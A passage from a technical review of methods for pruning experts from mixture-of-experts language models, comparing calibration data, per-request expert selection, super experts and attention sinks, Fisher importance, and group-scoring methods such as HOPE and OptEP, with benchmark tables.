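| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Programming only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

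Removing each group of experts lowered the score in that group's domain by 8 to 12 points and changed the other scores by about 2 points or less. A calibration sample without mathematics would not have shown that the experts in the second row matter.

Mixing domains in the calibration data doesn't fully solve the problem, because averaging usage across domains can hide an expert that specializes in one of them. Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, describe this for gpt-oss-20b, whose developers trained it with an unusually strong penalty for uneven loads. Each of its 32 experts per layer receives about 3.1% of all tokens. An expert might receive 3.8% of the tokens in mathematics and 2.4% in programming, but its average would be about the same as every other expert's.

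Removing a quarter of the experts with REAP lowered the model's score from 76.7 to 73.3 on competition mathematics and from 64.5 to 47.7 on graduate-level science. Ranking experts by total router probability instead gave a higher science score (56.9) but a much lower mathematics score (46.7). Kapusuzoglu and colleagues propose MESA, which repeatedly finds the domain that would lose the largest share of its routing and raises the scores of the experts that domain uses. MESA scored 65.5 on science and 63.3 on mathematics. Its largest loss on any benchmark was 13 points, compared with 17 for REAP, though the mathematics scores of the pruned models are uncertain by 6 to 10 points.

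### Studies that found a smaller effect

Some researchers report that the choice of calibration data hardly matters. *OMP-MoE* (2026) describes removing half the experts from Qwen3-30B using 16 to 256 samples from C4 or WikiText-2, a set of encyclopedia articles. The average score on multiple-choice tests stayed between 0.612 and 0.643. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned gpt-oss-20b by searching for the set of experts that best reproduces each layer's output. Using more than a small calibration sample did not consistently improve results. English text worked well for tests in seven languages under moderate pruning, but results worsened faster under heavy pruning.

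These tests may have been unable to detect the damage. C4 and WikiText-2 are both general prose, and a model can keep high multiple-choice scores while losing other abilities. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Frequency left Qwen3-30B unable to write programs, although its multiple-choice score of 0.732 was almost the same as before. The results for gpt-oss-20b have another weakness. Salim and colleagues report an MMLU score of 56.3% for the unpruned model and higher scores after pruning, whereas Kapusuzoglu and colleagues measured 84.0% for the same unpruned model. The lower score suggests that the test didn't measure the model's full ability.

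Experts can also be partly interchangeable. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the domain of the calibration data replaced 22–30% of the selected experts. Replacing 25–27% of the selection changed final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. The method includes distillation, which trains the smaller model to imitate the original and may have recovered some of the accuracy lost to a poor selection.

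Experts can also be ranked without calibration data or running the model. *AIMER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the average absolute size of an expert's weights by their root mean square and deletes the experts with the highest values. Four weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a value of 1, while 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.5, so the method keeps experts whose weights are concentrated in a few large numbers. Across five models, AIMER had or tied for the best average rank when compared with scores calibrated on C4, a web text dataset. These scores included Frequency, EAN and REAP but not MAN. The result implies that web text can be a misleading guide to general use. AIMER cannot favor a particular task, so calibration data matched to the task remain useful for that purpose.

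### Choosing experts for each request

Kleinegger and Alistarh's method, KEEP, selects a new set of experts for each request without deleting any. The full model first processes the prompt while the program counts how often the router selects each expert. A formula fitted in advance predicts each expert's impact on the answer from these counts. The program then keeps the top half or quarter of the experts in each layer and blocks the rest until the answer is complete.

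The prediction step is necessary because the model relies on different experts when it reads a prompt than when it answers. The quarter of experts with the highest impact during the prompt included only 57–59% of those with the highest impact during the answer. To fit the formula, Kleinegger and Alistarh recorded the model's answers to 3,584 prompts and used linear regression to relate the counts from each prompt to impact during its answer. They measured an expert's impact as its total of gate weight times output norm, divided by the total for all experts in the layer. Like RCN, this measure still reflects how often an expert is used, which is appropriate when the aim is to serve one particular answer. As input to the formula, simple counts worked as well as a measure of impact.

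Kleinegger and Alistarh compared KEEP with REAP and with the method from *SlimWise* (2026), in which the full model reads the prompt and one fixed pruned model writes every answer. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming.

| Model | Experts excluded | Unpruned | REAP | SlimWise | KEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50% | 86.2 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 85.1 |
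| | 75% | 86.2 | 58.8 | 68.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 50% | 89.1 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 88.5 |
| | 75% | 89.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50% | 90.0 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| | 75% | 90.0 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 87.3 |

SlimWise and KEEP both use the full model to read the prompt, so the gap between them comes from choosing experts for each request. With 75% of the experts excluded, that gap ranges from 10 to 31 points. Fixed sets of experts lowered scores most outside mathematics and programming. With half the experts excluded from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, REAP lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 82.2 to 52.0, while KEEP scored 81.0.

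*Dynamic Expert Pruning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Koo, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for systems in which one model plays several roles, such as planner and reviewer. A small language model reads each role's instructions and the task, then predicts which experts to keep. The full Qwen3-30B model averaged 82.2 on six tasks. With half its experts available, the dynamic method averaged 75.9, compared with 54.0 for REAP and 46.7 for Frequency. With a quarter available, the dynamic method averaged 63.4, REAP 6.7 and Frequency 1.2.

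These results weaken the argument that most experts can be permanently deleted because a model answers almost as well with a quarter of them. KEEP selects a different quarter for each request, and an expert blocked during one answer may be essential to the next. Low use within a request justifies leaving an expert out of that request, but deleting it requires evidence that it will have little impact on any future request that matters to the user. A calibration sample can provide that evidence only for the kinds of text it contains.

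Even frequent selection doesn't prove that an expert is needed. When half the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were blocked, the average score fell by only about one point, although the original router would have chosen blocked experts for about 20% of its selections. The remaining experts could evidently do most of what the blocked ones did.

KEEP has to store every expert, in main memory or on disk, and it needs them all each time it reads a prompt. It reduces the fast memory that the model uses while generating text. On a desktop computer with a 32-gigabyte graphics card, Kleinegger and Alistarh generated text from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next two to three times as fast as with llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally. Their system handles only one request at a time. A server that handles many requests at once would need the experts for all of them, which could be most of the experts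 in a layer. Permanently deleting experts remains useful for such a server, and for devices that can't store the whole model, if the operator knows what kinds of requests to expect.

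## Small sets of experts and dimensions that break a model when removed

Which experts a model can spare depends largely on the task, but a few seem necessary for almost every task. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found three such experts among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B. Without those three, the model responds to mathematics problems by repeating the same phrases until it reaches its length limit.

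### Finding super experts

Su and colleagues run text through the model and record the largest absolute value that each expert outputs. They call an expert a super expert if its value exceeds those of 99.5% of experts, its value is more than a tenth of the highest in the model, and it is in a layer where massive activations form (explained below). In Qwen3-30B, the four highest values are 744, 540, 430 and 63.5. The fourth is less than a tenth of the highest (74.4), so only three experts qualify, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3.

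The same three experts qualify on English, Chinese, mathematical, programming, legal and medical text. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two super experts and Mixtral-8x7B has one, but Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, found none in OLMoE or Moonlight.

The condition about layers is needed because some experts in the last layer also produce extreme values without being essential. Removing three of these experts from Qwen3-30B left its perplexity at 8.71, compared with 8.70 for the intact model. Removing the three super experts raised the perplexity to 59.86.

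### Massive activations and attention sinks

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token, and every layer adds its output to that list. A massive activation is a number in a hidden state that is orders of magnitude larger than the others. In Qwen3-30B, the router gives the three super experts very high scores on the first token of a text. An outlying weight in each super expert then produces an extreme output for that token. All three add to the same position in the hidden state, so the number there grows from layer 1 to layer 3. It then persists through nearly all later layers.

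An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention from later tokens although it carries little meaning. A token's attention weights over itself and earlier tokens must add up to one, so an attention head has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant. Attending to the first token does little harm because the vector that attention copies from it is small. According to Su and colleagues, the massive activation turns the first token into a sink. When the model rescales the hidden state, the activation shrinks the token's vectors but leaves them pointing in a direction that later tokens match closely, so attention to it stays high.

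Removing the three super experts eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by roughly 90%. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) deleted only the one extreme number from the output of the layer-1 super expert, and only on the first three tokens. Attention to the sink fell by two thirds from layer 3 onward, while a random change of the same size had much less effect.

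This is good evidence that super experts create the sink. It is less certain that losing the sink ruins the text, but results from other models offer some support. In gpt-oss-20b, every attention head has a built-in way to attend to no token at all. Removing that model's two super experts didn't lower its score on classifying online comments (0.631 before and 0.660 after). The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also describes an alternative attention formula that prevents both sinks and massive activations without weakening the model. Super experts may therefore be essential only in models whose attention has no alternative to the sink.

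### Scores by task

Su and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off for the first four benchmarks below and on for the rest. As a control, they removed three randomly chosen experts from the same layers as the super experts.

| Benchmark | Intact | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 79.5 | 76.1 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 79.3 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
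| MMLU (academic subjects) | 77.8 | 56.0 | 77.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 89.6 | 42.4 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61.6 | 18.7 | 61.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 88.0 | 1.4 | 88.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 80.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.9 | 0.0 | 41.9 |

A second control, which drew its random experts from any layer, gave almost the same results as the first. The damage is smallest on tasks where the model chooses between given answers, and close to total on tasks where it has to write a long solution.

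Ali and colleagues confirmed the effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Removing its two super experts lowered the average on nine tests to 58.0, compared with 66.8 after removing two other experts from the same layers. That 8.9-point loss is larger than the 6.0 points lost when they removed half of all experts using MoNE's ranking. Removing only one super expert lowered the average by 5.2 points but raised perplexity only from 9.45 to 9.76, so someone who checked only perplexity could easily have missed the damage.

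### How often the router selects super experts

Su and colleagues report the router's scores for super experts but not how often it selects them, which Aleksandrov and colleagues measured. Qwen3-30B selects 8 of 128 experts per token, so an even router would send 6.25% of tokens to each. Its super experts received between 0.1 and 1.3 times that share, or about 0.6% to 8% of tokens. The two super experts in gpt-oss-20b received about three times an even share. Super experts can therefore be used rarely, about as often as average, or heavily, so usage frequency is uninformative about this kind of importance. These results are not evidence that removing rarely used experts is especially dangerous.

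How often an expert is used also depends on whether usage is counted by token or by text. The texts in this test averaged about 150 tokens, so an expert with a tenth of an even share would receive roughly one token per text. In all 232 inputs that Aleksandrov and colleagues checked, the Qwen super experts produced their largest outputs on the same early token. Such an expert is used on less than 1% of tokens but in every text, and its effect on that one token reaches every later token through attention.

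Pruning experts by token frequency can therefore remove super experts. Aleksandrov and colleagues showed this with two versions of Qwen3-30B, which they had adapted to the comment task by training extra vectors to accompany the prompt. They removed the less-used half of the experts in each layer, then repeated the test, keeping the super experts and removing the same number of other experts instead.

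| Adapted version | Intact | Pruned by frequency | Pruned by frequency, super experts spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors added at the input | 0.816 | 0.330 | 0.803 |
| Vectors added in every attention layer | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0.768 |

A score of 0.330 is what a model gets for answering nothing, and neither frequency-pruned version gave a single readable answer.

When Ali and colleagues removed half the experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite using each of eight scores, only pruning by Frequency removed the more important of the model's two super experts. Pruning by EAN, which adds up an expert's output norms, or by REAP, which averages them after weighting by the gate, kept it. Restoring that expert to the frequency-pruned model raised accuracy by 5.3 to 5.5 points, which closed 83–91% of the gap to MoNE.

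For Qwen3-30B, the evidence on whether EAN and REAP spare the super experts is indirect. When Lasby and colleagues used each score to remove half of the experts, the model kept at least 95% of its coding ability. Su and colleagues' version could not write a working program without its three super experts, so pruning with either score probably left at least one of them in place. Pruning by Frequency doesn't always remove all three either. The model that Liu and colleagues pruned by Frequency on web text still did nearly as well as before on GSM8K, which is hard to reconcile with losing all of them.

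REAP's protection is weaker for experts that receive many tokens, because averaging dilutes a single extreme value. Suppose an expert has an output norm of 450 on the first token of each text and 1 on every other token it receives, with equal gate weights. Its average norm is about 38 if it receives 12 tokens per text, but about 4 if it receives 160. EAN adds up the norms instead, so extra tokens don't lower its score. A pruning program could also run Su and colleagues' test first and exclude the super experts it finds, whatever their scores.

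That would not protect every important expert. Ali and colleagues linked a loss of academic knowledge in OLMoE to the removal of a group of experts with outputs of ordinary size.

### Fisher importance

An expert is itself a small network, and researchers can score its parts separately. He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, score intermediate dimensions, which are the neurons inside an expert. Each one has a set of weights that read the expert's input and another set that write to its output. Their pruning method, Fisher-MoE, ranks these dimensions by Fisher importance, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small change in a weight:

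Fisher importance of a weight = average over samples of (gradient of the log-probability of the correct text)².

The score of a dimension is the sum of the Fisher importance of all its weights, divided by the length of the hidden state. Squaring the gradients keeps positive and negative values from canceling. For example, a weight with gradients of 2 and −2 on two samples has an average gradient of 0 but a Fisher importance of 4. A sample that never reaches an expert gives that expert's weights a gradient of zero. The score therefore has the same structure as total contribution, since it equals the share of samples that use the expert times the average squared gradient on those samples.

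Fisher importance is only a rough guide to the effect of deleting a weight. A small change δ in a weight shifts the predictions by an amount proportional to δ² times the weight's Fisher importance, but deletion changes the weight by its entire value. A weight of 0.01 with a Fisher importance of 100 ranks above a weight of 1 with a Fisher importance of 1, but by this formula, deleting the second would shift the predictions a hundred times as much.

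### Removing twelve dimensions

He and colleagues computed Fisher importance on 128 arithmetic problems for Qwen1.5-MoE, an older model with 60 experts per layer. They then set the 12 highest-scoring dimensions to zero, out of about 1.35 million. (An appendix gives the total as 2.03 million.)

| Benchmark | Form of the answer | Intact | 12 dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Worked solution | 35.9 | 0.8 |
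| MATH | Worked solution | 13.0 | 1.1 |
| HumanEval | Program | 32.6 | 4.3 |
| MBPP | Program | 24.6 | 17.0 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 59.3 | 53.4 |
| C-Eval (in Chinese) | Multiple choice | 59.3 | 57.4 |
| CMMLU (in Chinese) | Multiple choice | 60.7 | 59.3 |

Arithmetic collapsed and factual knowledge mostly survived, but this may reflect the length of the answers rather than arithmetic being stored in these dimensions. He and colleagues attribute the pattern to answer length. All the knowledge tests were multiple choice, and one of the two programming tests collapsed too. After the removal, 31% of the arithmetic answers merely echoed text and 7.5% were empty. Testing arithmetic with multiple-choice questions, or factual knowledge with long answers, would help separate the two explanations.

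The mechanism is probably the same as for super experts. On average, the 12 dimensions had activations 7 to 450 times the median, and removing them reduced attention to the first token in the middle layers from 32–44% to 7–18%. As a control, He and colleagues removed about 4% of all dimensions, chosen because they ranked in the lower half for all eight tasks. Attention to the first token hardly changed, and the GSM8K score fell only to 31.2.

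The experiment had no control that removed 12 other dimensions with similarly large activations. This control matters because the gradient for a dimension's output weights is proportional to its activation, so large activations automatically raise Fisher importance. Choosing the dimensions with the largest activations might have found much the same set.

### Choosing the size of the component

He and colleagues also removed half of the expert weights from Qwen1.5-MoE in several ways. The first four pruned versions below lost whole experts, and the last two lost dimensions. The averages cover nine benchmarks.

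| What the ranking used | Average | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 43.3 | 35.9 | 59.3 |
| Usage frequency of experts | 15.7 | 1.9 | 26.3 |
| Average gate weight of experts | 12.4 | 1.9 | 37.2 |
| Size of the experts' weights | 11.8 | 1.7 | 18.6 |
| Fisher importance of experts | 26.4 | 18.0 | 37.9 |
| Fisher importance of dimensions, half removed from each expert | 38.7 | 35.0 | 50.3 |
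| Fisher importance of dimensions, half removed from the whole model | 43.4 | 27.2 | 49.0 |

Fisher importance beat the three other scores, but the comparison leaves out EAN and REAP, which also measure what an expert outputs. Ranking dimensions instead of whole experts helped about as much as changing the score, and far more on OLMoE. There, ranking whole experts by Fisher importance gave an average of 18.0, barely above the 17.1 for usage frequency, while ranking dimensions gave 27 to 33.

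For example, suppose two experts have four dimensions each, and the damage from removing several dimensions is the sum of each dimension's impact.

| Expert | Impacts of its dimensions | Total impact |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Y | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |

If half the weights must be removed, pruning by a ranking of experts removes expert X and does 10 units of damage. Pruning by a ranking of dimensions removes the three useless dimensions of X and one dimension of Y, which does 3 units of damage. The ranking of experts places X below Y, even though X contains the most important dimension.

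The important part can be smaller than a whole expert. Each expert in Qwen3-30B has about 4.7 million weights. Su and colleagues deleted one weight from each of the three super experts, and the model again produced repetitive text, though they show this with a sample answer instead of benchmark scores. The whole expert is essential if a method can only keep or delete it, but a method that can remove parts of an expert may need to keep very little of it.

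Ranking dimensions instead of whole experts helped only slightly in newer models. He and colleagues removed half the expert weights from Qwen3-30B, which then averaged 60.6 on reasoning benchmarks when they ranked experts and 63.5 when they ranked dimensions. For Qwen3.5-35B, the averages were 75.2 and 75.8. All four averages are higher than those of the unpruned models (51.3 and 70.8), which suggests that the tests understated the unpruned models' abilities. For example, the unpruned Qwen3-30B scored 61.9 on GSM8K in these tests, while Su and colleagues measured 89.6.

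The results still depend on the calibration data when dimensions within experts are removed instead of whole experts. When He and colleagues calibrated on arithmetic alone, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 5.5 on the coding benchmark HumanEval after they removed half the dimensions from each expert, and 7.3 after they removed half the experts by Fisher importance.

Removing dimensions makes the model faster because every expert becomes smaller. With half the dimensions removed from each expert, Qwen1.5-MoE produced text 21% faster and needed 15.1 gigabytes of memory instead of 26.7. But researchers can't count exactly how often each dimension is used, as they can for whole experts, because the neurons inside a SwiGLU expert rarely output zero.

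## Removing experts in groups

Removing half of Qwen3-30B's experts deletes 3,072 at once, but REAP and RAZOR score each expert individually. Liu and colleagues also checked their low-compute estimate only against single removals. Estimates based on single experts can be too high or too low for a group, because experts can replace each other, add to each other's effects or cancel them.

### Why separate scores can mislead

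Suppose a router selects one expert per token. On half of the tokens, it ranks expert A first, B second and C third. On the other half, it ranks B first, A second and C third. A and B always output 6, and C always outputs −2.

| Experts removed | Layer's output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| A and B | −2 | 8 |

Removing either expert alone does no harm because the other can replace it. RAZOR, whose formula includes the router's replacement, measures no damage for either expert and would delete both. REAP ignores replacements and gives both a score of 6, so it would probably keep both, which wastes memory but preserves the output. A method that measures single deletions more accurately can therefore choose a worse group of experts to delete.

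Suppose the router selects experts D and E for the same token, and each raises the score of the correct next word by 2. That word leads the next-highest-scoring word by 3. Removing either expert cuts the lead to 1, so the model still predicts the correct word, but removing both puts it 1 behind. Squared error partly reflects this, since it is 4 for removing either expert and 16 for removing both, twice the sum of the separate errors. If E lowered the word's score by 2 instead, it would cancel D's effect. Removing either expert would still give a squared error of 4, but removing both would leave the score unchanged.

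When removing either of two groups of experts does little damage, removing both can also do little damage. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text. One group contained the 727 least-used experts, and the other contained experts classified as exclusive to vision. The groups did not overlap and together made up 24% of all experts. No test score fell by more than 5 percentage points when either group or both were removed. Removing 1,454 random experts lowered the score on V\*, a test of finding details in images, by 11.6 points. If the two groups had been each other's main backup, removing both should have lowered scores much more.

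### Scoring pairs with HOPE

In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues at Amazon present HOPE, which scores pairs of experts as well as single ones. Let a be the size of an expert's contribution to a token, which is its gate weight times its output norm. If a token loses experts i and j, HOPE measures the loss as

(a_i + a_j)² = a_i² + a_j² + 2 × a_i × a_j.

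The last term is the extra cost of removing both experts. Tseng and colleagues prove that this kind of loss limits the squared substitution error, the error from swapping removed experts for their replacements:

squared substitution error ≤ (1 + ρ)² × (sum of a over the removed experts that the router had selected)².

Here ρ is the largest output norm in the layer divided by the smallest. If norms range from 1 to 10, the factor (1 + ρ)² is 121, so the limit may be far above the real error. But the factor is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group has the lowest limit.

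HOPE stores the averages in a matrix F, with one row and one column per expert. The diagonal entry for an expert is the average of its a², and the entry for a pair is the average of a_i × a_j. The predicted damage from removing a group is the sum of its diagonal entries plus twice the entry for each pair in the group. Here is an invented matrix for three experts.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
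| X | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 6 |

If two experts must be removed, the diagonal terms alone would select X and Y. With the pair terms included, the total is 4 + 5 + 2 × 3 = 15 for X and Y, 15 for Y and Z, and 10 for X and Z, so HOPE removes X and Z.

A real layer has too many possible groups to compare. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to remove half of 128 experts. HOPE instead gives each expert a variable p, which is 1 if the expert goes and 0 if it stays, and solves a quadratic program:

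minimize the sum of p_i × p_j × F_ij over all i and j, with the total of p fixed.

The solver lets each p take any value between 0 and 1, and HOPE then removes the experts with the highest values. In a test on Qwen3.5-122B, rounding the values this way worsened the result by only 0.04% on average. HOPE took about 7% longer than REAP, including the solver's time.

If every pair entry is zero, HOPE removes nearly the same experts as REAP. Each diagonal entry is the average of an expert's squared contributions, whereas the REAP score is the average of the contributions themselves. For contributions of 1 and 3, the diagonal entry is 5 and the squared REAP score is 4. The difference is the variance of the contributions, and it barely changes the order of the experts. On Qwen3.5-122B, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

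### Averaging over rare pairs

The proof uses averages over all tokens, but in practice HOPE averages each pair only over the tokens for which the router selects both experts. Tseng and colleagues chose this kind of average, which REAP also uses for single experts, to avoid underweighting pairs that are rarely selected together but contribute strongly when they are.

The choice of average makes a large difference. Suppose two experts each contribute 2 whenever the router selects them. Each receives 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, and they share only 10 tokens. Averaging over all tokens gives diagonal entries of 0.4 and a pair entry of 0.004, while conditional averaging gives 4 for all three. The conditional pair entry would still be 4 if the experts shared a single token, but it would be 0 if they shared none.

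In GLM-4.5-Air, the off-diagonal entries of F averaged 33% of the diagonal ones, which Tseng and colleagues take as evidence that interactions are too large to ignore. But most of the 33% comes from the conditional averaging, which gives rare pairs as much weight as common ones. The model's router selects 8 of 128 experts, so with averages over all tokens, the figure could be at most 7 ÷ 127, or 5.5%. The conditional averaging also means that the version of HOPE in the experiments no longer minimizes the limit in the proof.

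### Backups and cancelling outputs

HOPE can't detect when two experts can substitute for each other. In the matrix above, the entry for X and Z is zero because the router never selects them together. They may do unrelated work, or they may do the same work. If they do the same work, only one is needed at a time, and HOPE removes both when it should have kept one.

HOPE also cannot detect outputs that cancel, because it multiplies norms, which are never negative. For two contributions of 5 and −5, it predicts a joint loss of (5 + 5)² = 100, although removing both would not change the total.

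Outputs that fully reinforce each other also seem to be rare. In three models, *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) measured the angles between the outputs of experts that the router selected for the same token. The cosine is 1 for outputs in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and its average absolute value was only 0.040 to 0.045. With a cosine of 0.04, removing two contributions of size 2 gives a squared error of 8.3, close to the sum of the separate errors (8) and far below HOPE's 16.

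Abbasi and colleagues also compared choosing experts one by one with choosing them jointly, which takes into account the real interactions between their outputs. In 95% of cases, ignoring these interactions raised the error by at most 1.8% to 3.2%, depending on the model. But their method chooses which experts to load for a batch of texts at each step, not which to delete. The interactions also grew as tokens lost more experts.

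HOPE may therefore help for a different reason, namely that it avoids taking several important experts from the same token. Song and Zheng give a formula for such a loss when no replacements arrive. If y is the layer's original output,

change in output = (sum of g × (f − y) over the removed experts) ÷ (1 − their total gate weight).

Renormalizing the remaining gate weights means dividing them by 0.75 after removing one expert with a weight of 0.25, and by 0.5 after removing two such experts. Removing both can therefore do more damage than the sum of removing each alone, even if the experts' outputs are perpendicular. In a real model, replacement experts reduce this effect.

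### HOPE's results in 54 configurations

Tseng and colleagues compared HOPE with REAP, EAN, Frequency and MAN (the average output norm) in 54 configurations, using three models and two calibration sets. They tested six pruning levels on Tulu 3 (a suite of eight benchmarks) and three on SWE-Bench Pro (731 software engineering tasks).

HOPE had the best average rank, 2.07 out of 5, and came first in 39% of the 54 configurations. Frequency came last in 43 of them. With half the experts removed, HOPE's average rank improved to 1.58, compared with 2.42 for REAP. The table gives the percentage of SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved at that level of removal.

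| Model | Calibration data | Unpruned | Frequency | EAN | REAP | MAN | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming exercises | 41.8 | 34.1 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 37.5 | 42.3 |
| | Software repair | 41.8 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming exercises | 50.2 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 39.6 | 41.8 | 43.8 |
| | Software repair | 50.2 | 45.6 | 51.8 | 46.8 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
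| GLM-4.5-Air | Programming exercises | 28.7 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 26.9 | 23.7 | 28.9 |
| | Software repair | 28.7 | 1.7 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 26.7 | 28.9 |

HOPE beat REAP in every row, by 2.8 points on average. EAN, which retains frequency, did best on the largest model with both calibration sets. In the third row, EAN beat HOPE by 4.5 points, HOPE's largest deficit anywhere, and Frequency also beat HOPE. HOPE came last in only one configuration, with 20% of experts removed from the same model, and Frequency came first in that configuration.

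HOPE's advantage is much less clear on Tulu 3. With half the experts removed, HOPE averaged only 0.2 points more than REAP, and REAP did better on GLM-4.5-Air with both calibration sets. At 40% removal, tested only on Tulu 3, HOPE, REAP and MAN tied with an average rank of 2.33. So the results don't show HOPE's lead growing steadily as more experts are removed.

The Tulu 3 scores are also a doubtful measure of the damage done by pruning. The unpruned Qwen3.5-122B scored 26.7% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, and GLM-4.5-Air's score on mathematics rose from 33.7% to 66.8% after REAP removed half its experts. The tests limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off the unpruned models before they finished.

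### Reconstructing the layer's output

Another way to choose a group is to compare the layer's output before and after pruning. OptEP, by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, multiplies each expert's router score by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. It tunes these numbers together to keep the layer's output close to the original, then keeps the experts with the highest numbers. Because OptEP uses the experts' outputs instead of their norms, it can account for both backups and cancellation. For experts A and B above, lowering A's number changes the layer's output little if B's stays high, but lowering both changes it a lot. OptEP takes more computation because it needs every expert's output for every calibration token, including the experts that the router didn't select.

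One version of OptEP gives each expert an equal influence on the choice. It weights a token's error by the sum of 1/n over the experts the token uses, where n is the number of calibration tokens an expert receives. If a token's two experts receive 1,000 and 10 tokens, its weight is 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101. Every expert adds a total weight of 1 over all its tokens, however rarely the router selects it.

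This version beat all earlier pruning methods in 18 of 22 combinations of model, task and pruning level. In the other four, it trailed the best earlier method by at most 0.5 points. The gains were largest under heavy pruning. These are the percentages of MATH-500 problems solved with three quarters of the experts removed.

| Model | Unpruned | Frequency | REAP | OptEP, unweighted | OptEP, equal influence |
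|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 96.4 | 1.4 | 76.1 | 88.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6 | 0.1 | 84.1 | 87.8 | 91.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 97.9 | 26.5 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 80.5 |

The last two columns differ only in whether frequently used experts count for more. Removing the effect of frequency improved scores in 16 of the 22 combinations, by up to 9 points, but lowered the score by 5 points on Qwen3-30B in the table. It usually helped even when the calibration data came from the same domain as the test.

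Mixtral-8x7B has only eight experts per layer, so Markovic-Voronov and colleagues could check all 70 ways to keep four of them. Models pruned by this exhaustive search scored within 3 points of those pruned by OptEP. But with so few experts to spare, even OptEP's nearly optimal choice lowered the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 47.6 to 12.9, only slightly above REAP's 11.5. Adjusting the weights of the remaining experts raised the score to 28.2.

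### Choosing experts that differ

In *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, Wang, Tao and colleagues look for overlap in the experts' average outputs. In the two models they studied, the number of independent directions among these averages was at most about 65% of the number of experts. Their method, PEEP, selects one expert at a time to keep, each time choosing the expert whose average output adds the most useful direction missing from those already selected. If three experts have average outputs of (4, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), keeping the two with the largest outputs would lose the second coordinate, while PEEP would keep the third expert and one of the others.

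A combination of the other experts can replace a removed expert only if their weights are adjusted, and PEEP makes no adjustments. The same condition applies to the redundant units that Casper and colleagues studied in image classifiers. A second method, DCEP, does not rely on combinations. It chooses which experts to keep so that each removed expert closely matches a kept one in the average and spread of its outputs.

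Both methods use usage frequency to decide which experts' outputs are most important to preserve. Wang and colleagues tested whether this helps by leaving the frequencies out. The table shows average scores across all tasks.

| Model | Experts removed | PEEP without frequency | PEEP with frequency | DCEP without frequency | DCEP with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 25% | 43.6 | 42.9 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
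| | 50% | 29.8 | 30.5 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 70.0 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| | 50% | 46.1 | 57.1 | 51.0 | 58.8 |

Including frequency in the ranking raised scores by 4 to 11 points on Qwen3-30B and made almost no difference on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Frequency was a poor criterion by itself. With half of Qwen3-30B's experts removed, ranking by frequency alone gave an average of 29.4 on four general tests, compared with 55.9 for REAP and 56.7 for PEEP. Either PEEP or DCEP had the best average in each of the eight combinations of model, pruning level and type of task, although the lead over REAP was often less than a point.

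### Measuring impact after normalization

*FN-Prune* (Li and Xu, 2026) still scores one expert at a time, but it measures the expert's impact later, after the expert's output has joined the hidden state and the next layer has rescaled the whole state to a standard size (RMSNorm). Suppose the hidden state is (8, 6) and includes contributions of (4, 3) and (5, 0) from two experts, both with a norm of 5. Removing (4, 3) leaves (4, 3), which points in the same direction as (8, 6), so the rescaled state doesn't change. Removing (5, 0) leaves (3, 6), which points in a different direction, so the rescaled state changes by a squared distance of 0.42.

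FN-Prune averages this squared distance over all calibration tokens, so the score is a form of total contribution. The score may be too low for contributions like (4, 3), because the hidden state also continues to later layers without rescaling. If that state is half as large, whatever later layers add to it has twice the relative effect.

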